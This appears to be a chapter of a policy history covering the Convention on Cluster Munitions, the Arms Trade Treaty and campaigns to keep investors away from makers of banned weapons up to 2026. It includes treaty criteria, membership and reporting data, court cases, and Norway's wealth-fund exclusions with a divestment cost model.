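In November 2006 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See asked the CCW's review conference to start negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. States including the United States, Russia and China opposed this, and the conference agreed only to further expert discussions. Norway then announced that it would host its own talks, which became known as the Oslo Process.

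According to *Banning Evil*, an article in a student journal, cluster munitions made up 40 percent of Norway's arsenal, presumably meaning its artillery ammunition, and had a failure rate below 1 percent. The government that took office in 2005 still suspended their use. The article lists the core group as Norway, Ireland, New Zealand, Peru, Mexico, Austria and the Holy See.

In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at a conference in Oslo agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether some types were acceptable. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. States had to endorse the Wellington declaration to take full part in the final negotiations, a similar requirement to the one used for the landmine treaty.

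Those negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. The rules again allowed a two-thirds vote, and the chair again never called one. Human Rights Watch's *111 nations agree landmark ban cluster bombs* (2008) dates the agreement to 28 May. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* counts 94 states that signed in Oslo that December. The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications. A rival attempt to write a weaker protocol in the CCW failed in 2011.

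*The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (Bolton and Nash, 2010) uses this campaign to examine coalitions of middle powers and campaign groups. Because such a coalition cannot coerce anyone, Bolton and Nash think it does best when it reframes the debate, publishes credible data and shifts the burden of proof. They also advise campaigners to keep some independence from the governments that fund them, a concern here because Norway both led the talks and helped pay for the campaign. Nash coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, so the article is partly an insider's account of his own success.

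### A ban with narrow exclusions

Most governments in the Oslo Process agreed that some cluster munitions should be banned. Several wanted to exempt their own, usually because the bomblets had self-destruct mechanisms or low failure rates in tests. If the negotiators had begun by listing the unacceptable types, campaigners would have had to prove that each type belonged on the list.

The draft treaty defined cluster munitions broadly and left room for exclusions. Any government that wanted to keep a weapon had to explain why that weapon did not cause the same harm. This reversed the usual burden of proof under the laws of war, where critics generally have to show that a weapon is unlawful. *Unacceptable harm*, a history of the treaty from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses the title "Dublin: define and conquer" for its chapter on the final conference.

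The final text covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes weapons that dispense smoke, flares or chaff, those designed only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. Any other weapon with submunitions under that limit escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
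- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The limits on number and weight rule out weapons that saturate an area with small bomblets. The targeting requirement is meant to stop a submunition from exploding wherever it happens to land, and the two electronic features reduce the danger from any that fail. Three weapons show how strict the combination is:

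| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Detects a single target | Both electronic features | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British L20A1 shell | 49 | 0.3 kg | No | No | Yes |
| American CBU-105 bomb | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French-Swedish BONUS shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Yes | No |

The criteria set no maximum failure rate. An outsider can check most of them against a weapon's design, whereas a 1 percent limit on failures would have led to repeated arguments about tests. But the negotiators did not derive "fewer than ten" or "four kilograms" from medical evidence. The thresholds suited weapons that France, Germany and Sweden wanted to keep, and did not exempt the American bomb, even though it also searched for individual vehicles.

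The targeting requirement also complicates the later debate on autonomous weapons. A BONUS submunition scans the ground with sensors and fires when it detects something that resembles an armoured vehicle, so it fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2008 governments treated that ability as a safeguard for civilians and exempted such weapons from the ban. Governments negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to exempt them again.

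### Britain changes sides

Britain used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003. At first it tried to keep the issue in the CCW. In March 2007 it withdrew its two oldest types but kept the L20A1 shell, whose M85 bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism, and a rocket for Apache helicopters.

The argument for the M85 depended on its reliability, and tests had put its failure rate at roughly 1 to 2 percent. In late 2007 a study of M85 strikes in Lebanon by Norwegian researchers and Colin King, a British bomb disposal expert, found that about 10 percent of the self-destructing bomblets had failed. Britain had defended the weapon on humanitarian grounds, so this evidence damaged its case more than a general moral objection would have.

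Petrova, in a 2016 study of the British reversal, calls this kind of pressure "rhetorical entrapment". A government that justifies its position by appealing to a principle finds it hard to ignore evidence that the position violates that principle. She also describes "normative enticement", in which a government supports a new standard because it wants the credit for doing so. Retired British commanders also called publicly for a ban as the Dublin conference opened. On 28 May 2008, Prime Minister Gordon Brown instructed his negotiators to support a ban that included both remaining weapons, although the Ministry of Defence had wanted to keep them. Other reluctant governments soon followed.

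Human Rights Watch credits the shift by Britain and others to its own work countering American pressure on NATO allies. The campaign probably mattered, but Britain also obtained a clause at Dublin that lets members fight alongside allies who have not joined the treaty. Without that clause, Brown might have found the ban much harder to accept.

Britain is a good case for examining Richard Price's argument that campaigns can change what armies regard as useful. The defence ministry's view of cluster munitions seems to have changed less than the prime minister's. The campaign persuaded the prime minister that the weapons were not worth the political damage, so it did not need to persuade the army that they were useless. Britain finished destroying more than 190,000 of them in 2013.

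### What members have done

The convention had 112 states parties and 12 signatories in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any state party since 2008. The figures come from *Cluster Munition Monitor*, an annual report by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which, like its landmine counterpart, has an interest in its treaty's reputation.

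Members have destroyed their stockpiles even more thoroughly than members of the landmine treaty have. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Monitor, states that 42 countries have destroyed everything they declared, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023 (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). Six members keep live munitions for research and training, as the treaty allows. Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions containing 3,150 bomblets.

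Clearance has gone more slowly. Eleven members still have contaminated land, and none finished clearing theirs in 2025. The Monitor counts 11 members that have finished clearance, but a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) working paper counts 18 of the 28 that reported contamination. Members released 114 square kilometres of land in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024. About $116 million went to the problem in 2025, but Germany spent $33.2 million of it on its own contaminated land, a military site closed to the public. Chad had no money even to warn people about the danger.

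Only about half of the members regularly file the annual reports the treaty requires. Private companies may also weaken the treaty. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, American and Bulgarian firms. Bulgaria is a member, and the treaty forbids members to assist anyone in a banned activity. If Bulgaria lets the Bulgarian firm take part, it will be hard to argue that the country is complying.

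### Use in Syria and Ukraine

The treaty did not stop non-members from using cluster munitions in the two wars where these weapons have done the most recorded harm since 2010. Syrian government forces used them in hundreds of attacks. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) dates their use in Syria to 2012–24 and reports none since the Assad government fell, though unexploded bomblets still cause casualties there.

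Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukraine has used them as well. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports that Russia considers the weapons lawful and blames the humanitarian problems on improper use. Drones now drop submunitions from old stocks, a practice that Mine Action Review (2026) describes as a pervasive and growing threat in Ukraine.

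The coalition recorded 1,172 casualties worldwide in 2022, its highest annual figure, and 1,063 in 2025. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties. Attacks caused 946, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the treaty, and unexploded remnants caused the other 117. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was known.

As with landmines, the countries most likely to use the weapon may not have joined the treaty, so stockpile destruction is better evidence of the treaty's effect than whether members use the weapon. Britain and Norway both had stockpiles that their armed forces wanted to keep.

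### The American transfers

The United States never joined the convention, but for years it acted as if cluster munitions carried a stigma. After 2003 its only known use was a strike in Yemen in 2009, and Congress restricted exports of types with failure rates above 1 percent.

In July 2023 President Biden waived that restriction and began sending Ukraine cluster shells that the Pentagon said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, and the administration presented the transfer as a stopgap until factories could make more. Ukraine promised to record where it used the cluster shells and to keep them out of cities. According to *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*, Particle.news' automated summary of the 2025 Monitor, the United States had made at least seven transfers by October 2024.

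Biden's decision had a serious argument behind it. Russia was already using cluster munitions across Ukraine, and Ukraine would be firing the American shells on its own territory and living with the unexploded ones. But the decision also showed that American restraint had depended on having enough other ammunition.

Since then the United States has moved further from the convention. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the Pentagon, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. That December the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to it.

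Mines Action Canada (2026) lists new production in nine countries outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and two NATO members, Poland and Romania. Investor pressure helped push some earlier producers out of the business, but military demand has kept others in it. Signs of stigma remain among non-members. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) points out that Israel and Cambodia protested when they believed that others had used the weapon against them. Such a protest may reveal little about a government's own plans, however, as Israel's contract shows.

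### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania began to consider leaving the convention after the American transfers in July 2023, according to Humanity & Inclusion, the charity formerly called Handicap International. A year later, Lithuania's parliament voted to withdraw by 103 to 1, with four abstentions. The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, six months after Lithuania gave notice. The ICRC called it unprecedented for a state to withdraw from a global humanitarian treaty.

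Lithuania had no cluster munitions, so leaving the convention did not immediately strengthen its defences. Its defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them", as quoted in Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. He was asking for reciprocity, which humanitarian bans are not supposed to require. The American transfers probably made his argument easier to defend, because Lithuania's most important ally was now treating the weapon as necessary against Russia, which Lithuania also saw as a threat.

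Unlike the landmine treaty, the cluster munitions treaty has not had a series of withdrawals since then. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, which are among the countries most worried about Russia, could not leave because they had never joined. *Withdrawal symptoms*, an essay critical of the withdrawals, reports that similar arguments about both weapons have spread to Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Britain. In Norway, the chair of parliament's foreign affairs and defence committee has called these weapons "the most potent" means of protecting freedom.

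Members met in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026 and adopted a five-year plan that includes recruiting more countries. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports that 74 states parties attended and that Timor-Leste said it intended to join. Vanuatu had joined a year earlier, but neither country's membership would do much to reassure a government on Russia's border.

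## 2003–2026: the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates and does not ban

Governments buy rifles, artillery and aircraft for lawful defence as well as for repression, so campaigners concerned about the trade in ordinary weapons could not realistically ask for a ban. They asked for common rules on when a government must refuse a sale. Such rules depend more on large exporters than a ban does, because if one country refuses to sell artillery to an abusive government, another may make the sale. A country that destroys its landmines reduces the number of landmines even if other countries keep theirs.

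### Keeping the exporters in the room

Project Ploughshares traces the idea behind the Arms Trade Treaty to a 1978 UN General Assembly resolution and to a code of conduct that Nobel peace laureates, led by former Costa Rican president Oscar Arias, proposed in 1997. In October 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms launched the Control Arms campaign for a treaty. They delivered their Million Faces petition, then the largest photo petition ever made, to the UN Secretary-General.

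According to the Small Arms Survey (2014), a research project based in Geneva, the proposal gained little ground among governments until Costa Rica and Britain adopted it. Britain announced its support in September 2004. In October 2006 the two countries and five others submitted a General Assembly resolution to start work on common standards. Britain was a large arms exporter, so the coalition included a government that could lose sales.

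The United States cast the only vote against that resolution. In 2009 the Obama administration agreed to negotiate if the talks ran by consensus. Supporters accepted this because they wanted the biggest exporters to take part, although the same rule had led to the weak landmine protocol of 1996.

The first negotiating conference, in July 2012, ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time and Russia and others agreed. A final conference met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on the last day. Syria complained, among other things, that the text did not forbid arming rebel groups.

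This time supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where no state had a veto, and it passed on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* notes that two more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour. Russia, China and India abstained, according to Nepali Times' *Arms down*. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, after 50 ratifications.

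The Assembly vote stopped three governments from blocking the treaty, but the text kept the compromises that negotiators had made while every government had a veto. Jayantha Dhanapala, president of the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament group, welcomed the result but told Nepali Times that the treaty's human rights provisions and the range of weapons it covered fell short of what he had wanted.

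### Two articles and one sale

The United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of conventional arms, from warships and combat aircraft to small arms. Article 6 forbids a member to authorise a transfer in three situations:

- The transfer would violate a binding Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo.
- It would violate another international agreement that the member has joined.
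- The member knows, when it gives permission, that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians.

If none of these applies, Article 7 requires an exporting member to assess the risks before it approves the sale. It must consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider the risk of serious gender-based violence. If an "overriding risk" remains after the member has considered ways to reduce the risks, it must refuse the sale.

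The treaty leaves much to the exporter, as a hypothetical case shows. The air force of a country fighting a rebellion asks a treaty member for 1,000 unguided bombs. Bombs are not among the treaty's eight categories of weapons, but combat aircraft are, and Articles 6 and 7 also apply to exports of munitions that the listed weapons deliver.

Officials start with Article 6. It would require the exporter to refuse if the buyer were under a UN embargo, or if these were cluster bombs and the exporter had joined the ban on them. There is no embargo, and these are ordinary bombs. But UN investigators have found that the buyer's air force deliberately bombed two markets last year. If the exporter knows that the buyer will use the new bombs the same way, it must refuse, however useful the sale would be. Officials decide that two past attacks do not give them that knowledge. According to guidance from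 Control Arms (2026), they could not reach this conclusion by avoiding the evidence, because they must assess all relevant information reasonably available to the state as a whole, including UN findings.

Officials then apply Article 7. The bombs clearly could be used in a serious violation. The buyer promises to keep them away from towns, and the exporter plans to deliver them in batches so that it can stop if the buyer breaks that promise. Officials estimate that these measures cut the chance of a serious violation from 60 percent to 40 percent.

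The treaty does not define "overriding risk", so each government decides whether 40 percent qualifies. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared on joining that they must refuse a sale if the harm is more likely than not, which would not rule out this one. New Zealand declared that it would refuse whenever the risk was substantial, so it would probably refuse this sale. Another government might weigh the danger against the sale's contribution to peace and security, and approve it even at 60 percent. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recommended a transparent threshold for refusals.

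Suppose the exporter approves the sale and the air force bombs a third market. Under the treaty, members are only "encouraged" to reassess a licence when new information appears, and no outside body can overrule them. The sale might never appear in the exporter's annual report, because the reporting duty covers the eight categories of arms but not their munitions.

The absolute prohibitions have limits too. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a new Security Council embargo. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counts 14 UN embargoes in force during 2025 and describes clear evidence of arms reaching embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen.

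### An American signature and a Chinese accession

The United States signed the treaty in September 2013. American gun owners' groups feared that it would restrict private ownership, although the text affirms each state's right to control arms within its own territory. The Senate never approved the treaty. In April 2019 President Trump told the National Rifle Association's convention that he was withdrawing the US signature, and his government notified the UN that July. Under the Vienna Convention, that notice ended the country's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty's secretariat now lists the United States as having "signed but no longer intends to become a party".

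China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, making the Arms Trade Treaty the only one of the four humanitarian disarmament treaties to include any of the three major powers. This is a modest gain for the consensus strategy, because China assesses its own exports and can withhold information on grounds of national security.

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 members. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026) puts membership at 93 percent of European states but only 23 percent of Asian ones. *Universalisation* (2026), from the British government conference centre Wilton Park, counts 86 percent of the top 50 arms exporters as members or signatories. That figure overstates the treaty's reach, because it gives a small exporter the same weight as a large one and counts signatories as well as members. The secretariat still lists the United States, the largest exporter, as a signatory, and Russia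 has never signed.

### Fewer reports, and more of them secret

Members must report their arms exports and imports by 31 May each year. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gives the treaty secretariat's figures:

| Year covered | Reports due | Received by the next conference | Received by August 2026 | Share of reports kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
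| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The fall from 87 to 61 percent is partly misleading, because members have had a decade to submit late reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025. Measured at the first conference after each reporting year, the rate for 2025 was lower than for 2015 but higher than for 2018 or 2021. The growth in secrecy is harder to discount. Members published about 80 percent of the reports due for 2015, but only about 48 percent of those due for 2024.

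A published report may also reveal little. *The 2026 Report* (2026), from Control Arms' ATT Monitor project, found that the share of members filing meaningfully transparent reports had reached its lowest level. To count as meaningfully transparent, a report must be public, sort transfers by type of weapon, name the trading partners, distinguish licences from deliveries, and give quantities or values. Only 26 of the reports for 2024 qualified, 23 percent of those due, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. Peru produced the most detailed reports. ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026) reports that China, Brazil and Germany were among the members that missed the deadline for 2025.

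### Whether members sell differently

World arms transfers rose 9.2 percent between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025, according to figures cited by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The treaty aims to stop dangerous sales, not to shrink the trade, so this rise does not show that it failed. A better test would compare the change in members' sales to abusive governments after they joined with the change in such sales by similar exporters outside the treaty.

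The result would still be hard to interpret, because European Union countries might have refused many of the same exports without the treaty. These countries account for about a quarter of the world's arms exports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*. They had agreed to binding export criteria in 2008, six years before the treaty took effect.

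Several governments have stopped or limited arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen and to Israel over the war in Gaza. The Monitor's project lead, Andrea Edoardo Varisco, said at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) that such decisions were consistent with the treaty, but that the treaty was not always the main or explicit reason for them. He hoped members would supply practical cases to show its impact. The United States, which is not a member, made one of the best-known decisions in May 2024, when it paused a shipment of about 3,500 bombs to Israel because it feared they would be used in densely populated Rafah. It soon limited the pause to the 2,000-pound bombs and later lifted it.

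Courts have examined some of these sales, mostly under national and European licensing rules that resemble Article 7. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal found that Britain had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without deciding whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. The court could require the government to make a proper assessment, but could not determine its outcome. The government reviewed the strikes, described any violations as isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

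Court cases over arms exports to Israel have met the same difficulty. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeal court should have left the assessment to the minister, and told the minister to redo it. Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024 but continued to supply F-35 parts to a shared international pool, arguing that a halt would damage international security. In June 2025 the High Court held that this was a decision for ministers. In August 2025 Amnesty International told the treaty's members that defence contracts could never override their humanitarian obligations.

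### Regulation compared with prohibition

The Arms Trade Treaty has slightly more members than the cluster munitions ban but far fewer than the landmine ban. This gives only limited support to the argument that regulation attracts more states because it demands less of them. China's accession is better evidence for that argument than the membership total.

The stronger argument for regulating weapons rather than banning them is that many have legitimate uses. A ban on artillery would have deprived Ukraine of it as well as Russia, whereas a risk assessment lets an exporter supply one army and refuse another. That discretion also makes it easy to favour allies. Harvard's clinic reports that some European states have tolerated arms transfers to Ukraine more readily than transfers elsewhere, and that parts of the Global South consider this hypocritical. Whether a transfer would help a country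 resist invasion is relevant under Article 7, but an exporter that rarely publishes its reasons cannot easily show that it applied the same test to everyone.

Exporters' discretion also weakens stigma. A photograph of an exported rifle proves almost nothing without the licensing file, whereas one of a new cluster munition in the depot of a state that has joined the cluster munitions ban is evidence of a probable breach. Campaigners can shame a government for supplying a particular war, as they have over Yemen and Gaza, but they have to make the case again for the next buyer. Rules that relied on exporters to assess the risks of selling AI would have the same weakness.

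A regulatory treaty is also easier to evade than a ban. Amnesty International reports that arms still reach Sudan by indirect routes, some of which start in or pass through the territory of the treaty's members and signatories. A ban can be evaded in the same way, but customs officers who find a banned weapon do not have to work out what the sender knew about who would use it.

Membership has proved more stable under regulation than under the landmine ban. In 2025 and 2026, five countries left the ban, while Ecuador and Vanuatu joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty does not restrict which weapons its members may make or keep for their own defence, so a government that fears invasion has little reason to leave.

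## 2004–2026: campaigns against investment in banned weapons

The weapons treaties do not bind companies in countries that have not joined them, but many of these companies have lenders and shareholders in countries that have. Campaigners have tried to cut off this financing, first for makers of landmines and cluster munitions and later for makers of nuclear weapons.

### From a ban on assistance to a ban on investment

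The cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to assist anyone in an activity it bans, and the landmine treaty has a similar rule. Campaigners argue that a bank lending to a cluster bomb factory is assisting production. Norges Røde Kors' *Presiseringer og svar etter møte med Gjedrem-utvalget 7. august* (2026), a letter from the Norwegian Red Cross to a government committee, contends that these rules leave little doubt that they cover investing in companies that contribute to banned activity. But the treaties do not mention investment, so each government has had to interpret them. By October 2019, 11 states had passed laws against investing in cluster munitions and 37 had declared that the treaty already prohibited it, according to Stop Explosive Investments (2019), a campaign against financing the weapon.

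The argument is stronger for loans than for shares, because a loan gives the company money, whereas someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner.

Belgium passed the first law against investing in cluster munitions in March 2007, before the treaty banning them existed. The law extended an earlier ban on financing landmines. Opinio Juris' *Belgium Criminalizes Investing in Cluster Munitions* (2007) reported that banks could no longer lend to the makers of cluster bombs or own their shares or bonds. The Belgian bank KBC already had a blacklist, and its rival Fortis said it had stopped investing in such companies, so the law partly confirmed what large banks were already doing.

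The law exempted index funds, which buy every share in a market index, and loans for projects unrelated to the weapons. Belgium repeated both exceptions in a 2009 law on uranium weapons, according to BankTrack, a group that monitors banks. These exceptions are large because index funds hold many shares, and a loan for a civilian project can free a company's own money for weapons.

Campaign groups also research producers of banned weapons and publish lists of them, so that banks know which companies to avoid, along with lists of the institutions that finance them. *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, includes a "Red Flag List" of producers. Campaigners also grade investors' policies. An early report named 16 institutions as "runners-up" because their policies had loopholes, such as allowing indirect financing, according to the Arms Control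 Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009).

### Norway's case for exclusion

Norway invests its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, which is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns roughly 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The fund adopted ethical guidelines in 2004. In *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, the economist Tjøtta (2026) traces them to a committee that reported in 2003. The committee reasoned that someone who holds the door open for a bank robber shares the guilt, even if the robber could easily have got out alone. It thought owning shares in a company likely to commit grossly unethical acts could be complicity of the same kind.

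Tjøtta objects that the robbery has already happened, while the company's misconduct is only expected. This objection is weaker for a company that already makes cluster munitions, because the treaty forbids production itself. Tjøtta also thinks that reasoning by comparison can justify almost any exclusion. He would replace the written criteria with a randomly chosen jury of 12, which would vote in secret, give no reasons and need ten votes to exclude a company.

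For two decades a Council on Ethics examined companies and recommended exclusions, and the authorities published their decisions with reasons. By September 2026 the fund excluded 14 companies over nuclear weapons and two over cluster munitions, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN 2026). Ten of the 14 were American. The fund excluded BWX Technologies because it runs the largest American plant for highly enriched uranium, and Larsen & Toubro because it helps build India's nuclear-armed submarines. Reuters also lists 14, but with Thales in place of Honeywell.

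### The nuclear investment reports

PAX and ICAN apply the same method to nuclear weapons in the report series *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. In the edition before last, they identified 260 institutions with significant investments in or loans to nuclear weapons producers. Muñoz writes for ICAN in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number had fallen by a quarter since the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021.

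The number has since risen again. PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, counts 301 institutions between January 2023 and September 2025. They held over $709 billion in shares and bonds of 25 producers and had provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting.

The value of the shares and bonds had grown by more than $195 billion since the previous edition, probably in part because defence share prices rose. The totals do not measure spending on warheads, because companies such as Honeywell and Leonardo have large businesses outside nuclear weapons. The number of institutions is a better guide to whether investors are avoiding nuclear weapons producers, although the latest edition covers one more producer than the previous one.

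### Why a boycott may barely raise a company's costs

When an investor sells shares for ethical reasons, somebody else buys them. If enough investors sell, the price falls, and the company has to offer a higher return to attract new money. This higher cost of capital makes some projects unprofitable, so the company should grow more slowly.

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that this effect is usually tiny. In slides from 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen give an approximate formula for the extra return that excluded companies must offer compared with other companies:

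Extra return ≈ market risk premium × V × [γ ÷ (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of a safe asset. V is the excluded companies' fraction of the stock market, and γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own these companies' shares. The ratio γ/(1 − γ) is the boycotters' wealth divided by the wealth of all other investors. The correlation ρ measures how closely the excluded shares move with the rest of the market. If the two move almost together, other investors can swap other shares for excluded ones at little risk and need only a small discount to do so.

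For the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6 percent, an excluded share of 27 percent, a boycott by investors holding 2 percent of wealth, and a correlation of 0.93. The extra return comes to 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

The same method gives a rough estimate for arms makers. The 14 companies that Norway excludes over nuclear weapons had a combined value of about $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* (2026). That is roughly 1 percent of the world's stock market. Suppose their shares are about as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.7 with the rest of it. If only Norway's fund refuses to hold them, the extra return is 6% × 0.01 × (0.015 ÷ 0.985) × 0.51, or about 0.05 basis points. The table shows how wider boycotts would affect a company that raises $1 billion.

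| Share of investors' wealth in the boycott | Extra return (basis points) | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Norway's fund alone) | 0.05 | about $4,700 |
| 10% | 0.34 | $34,000 |
| 50% | 3.1 | about $310,000 |
| 90% | 27.5 | about $2.8 million |

The last row is the least reliable because the approximation gets worse as the boycott grows. But even if half of all investors refused to hold the shares, the cost would hardly matter to a company with a government contract worth billions. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

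When a company joined a widely used index of socially responsible American firms, its share price rose by about 0.24 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

*The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study of environmental, social and governance ratings that found a larger difference. A drop of one standard deviation in these ratings was associated with expected returns 13 basis points higher each month, or about 1.6 percent a year. But investors may demand higher returns from low-rated companies for other reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits, so the study does not show that boycotts raised the companies' costs.

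Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors buy shares in a company and use their votes to change it. This advice is awkward to apply to makers of banned weapons, because an investor who thinks the treaty prohibits owning their shares would have to break it to get a vote.

### Reputation, law and lost orders

The complicity argument does not depend on whether divestment raises weapon makers' cost of capital. In the 2003 committee's example, the accomplice is guilty even though the robber did not need the help. An investor can likewise refuse to profit from a weapon without expecting the refusal to stop its production.

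Campaigners do claim practical effects, mostly through reputation. ICAN argues that other investors consult the Norwegian guidelines when setting their own, and that letting the fund back into nuclear weapons companies would send a harmful signal about Norway's attitude to the weapons. Laws can also prohibit investors from buying, which reputation cannot. In the model, another investor will buy the shares once they are cheap enough, but a Belgian bank may not buy them at any price unless an exception applies. National laws don't bind foreign investors, however, and most of the nuclear producers that Norway excludes are American companies that can raise money at home.

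Campaigners cite Textron's exit from cluster bomb production more often than any other company's. The American company made the CBU-105, a cluster bomb that the treaty bans. In August 2016 it announced that it would stop making the bomb, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting US government approval for foreign sales. The Obama administration had held up a transfer to Saudi Arabia that spring, after Saudi forces used the bombs in Yemen.

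Norway's fund had excluded Textron since around the start of 2009, so the company made cluster bombs for more than seven years under investor pressure and stopped when orders dwindled. The timing suggests that customers mattered more than shareholders. Stigma may still have contributed, because civilian casualties in Yemen had made the sales politically difficult. A company that stopped making the weapon while it still had plenty of orders would be much better evidence that investor pressure works.

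Investors also have less influence over producers that are mostly state-owned, such as India's Bharat Dynamics, which is on PAX's list. Leaving one line of work may not be enough to satisfy an investor. ICAN reports that Norway first excluded Honeywell over nuclear weapons testing. That work seems to have ended, but the 2018 recommendation cited the company's part in making tritium for warheads.

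### The reversal since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments wanted more private investment in defence. PAX and ICAN describe a concerted push for this investment by officials and arms producers. Many institutions have kept their policies on nuclear weapons, but some have announced changes to them.

In June 2025 the European Commission moved to narrow the weapons exclusions in its rules for climate-related investment benchmarks. It replaced the vague term "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons", meaning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. The list covers weapons banned by treaties that most EU members have joined, and does not include nuclear weapons.

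Norway's review arose from a dispute over other companies. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy machinery, because of the risk that the companies were contributing to human rights violations in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department criticised the decision. That November, Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions and the government appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor.

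In its report of 15 October 2026, the committee proposed an exception for nuclear weapons producers based in allies of Norway that are recognised as nuclear powers under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This could lead the fund to invest tens of billions of dollars in defence companies, Fouche reports in *Le fonds souverain norvégien devrait investir dans les géants de la défense*. American, British and French producers could qualify, but India's Larsen & Toubro could not. The bans on investing in landmines and cluster munitions would stay, according to tportal's Croatian news report *Norveška ruši pravilo*.

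The exclusions that have survived in Norway and the EU cover weapons that their governments have renounced by treaty. Norway has not joined the nuclear ban and relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defence. Its finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, calls it a paradox that the fund cannot own companies that may be vital to the country's security. The Norwegian Red Cross replies that Norway buys weapons to defend itself but owns shares to make money.

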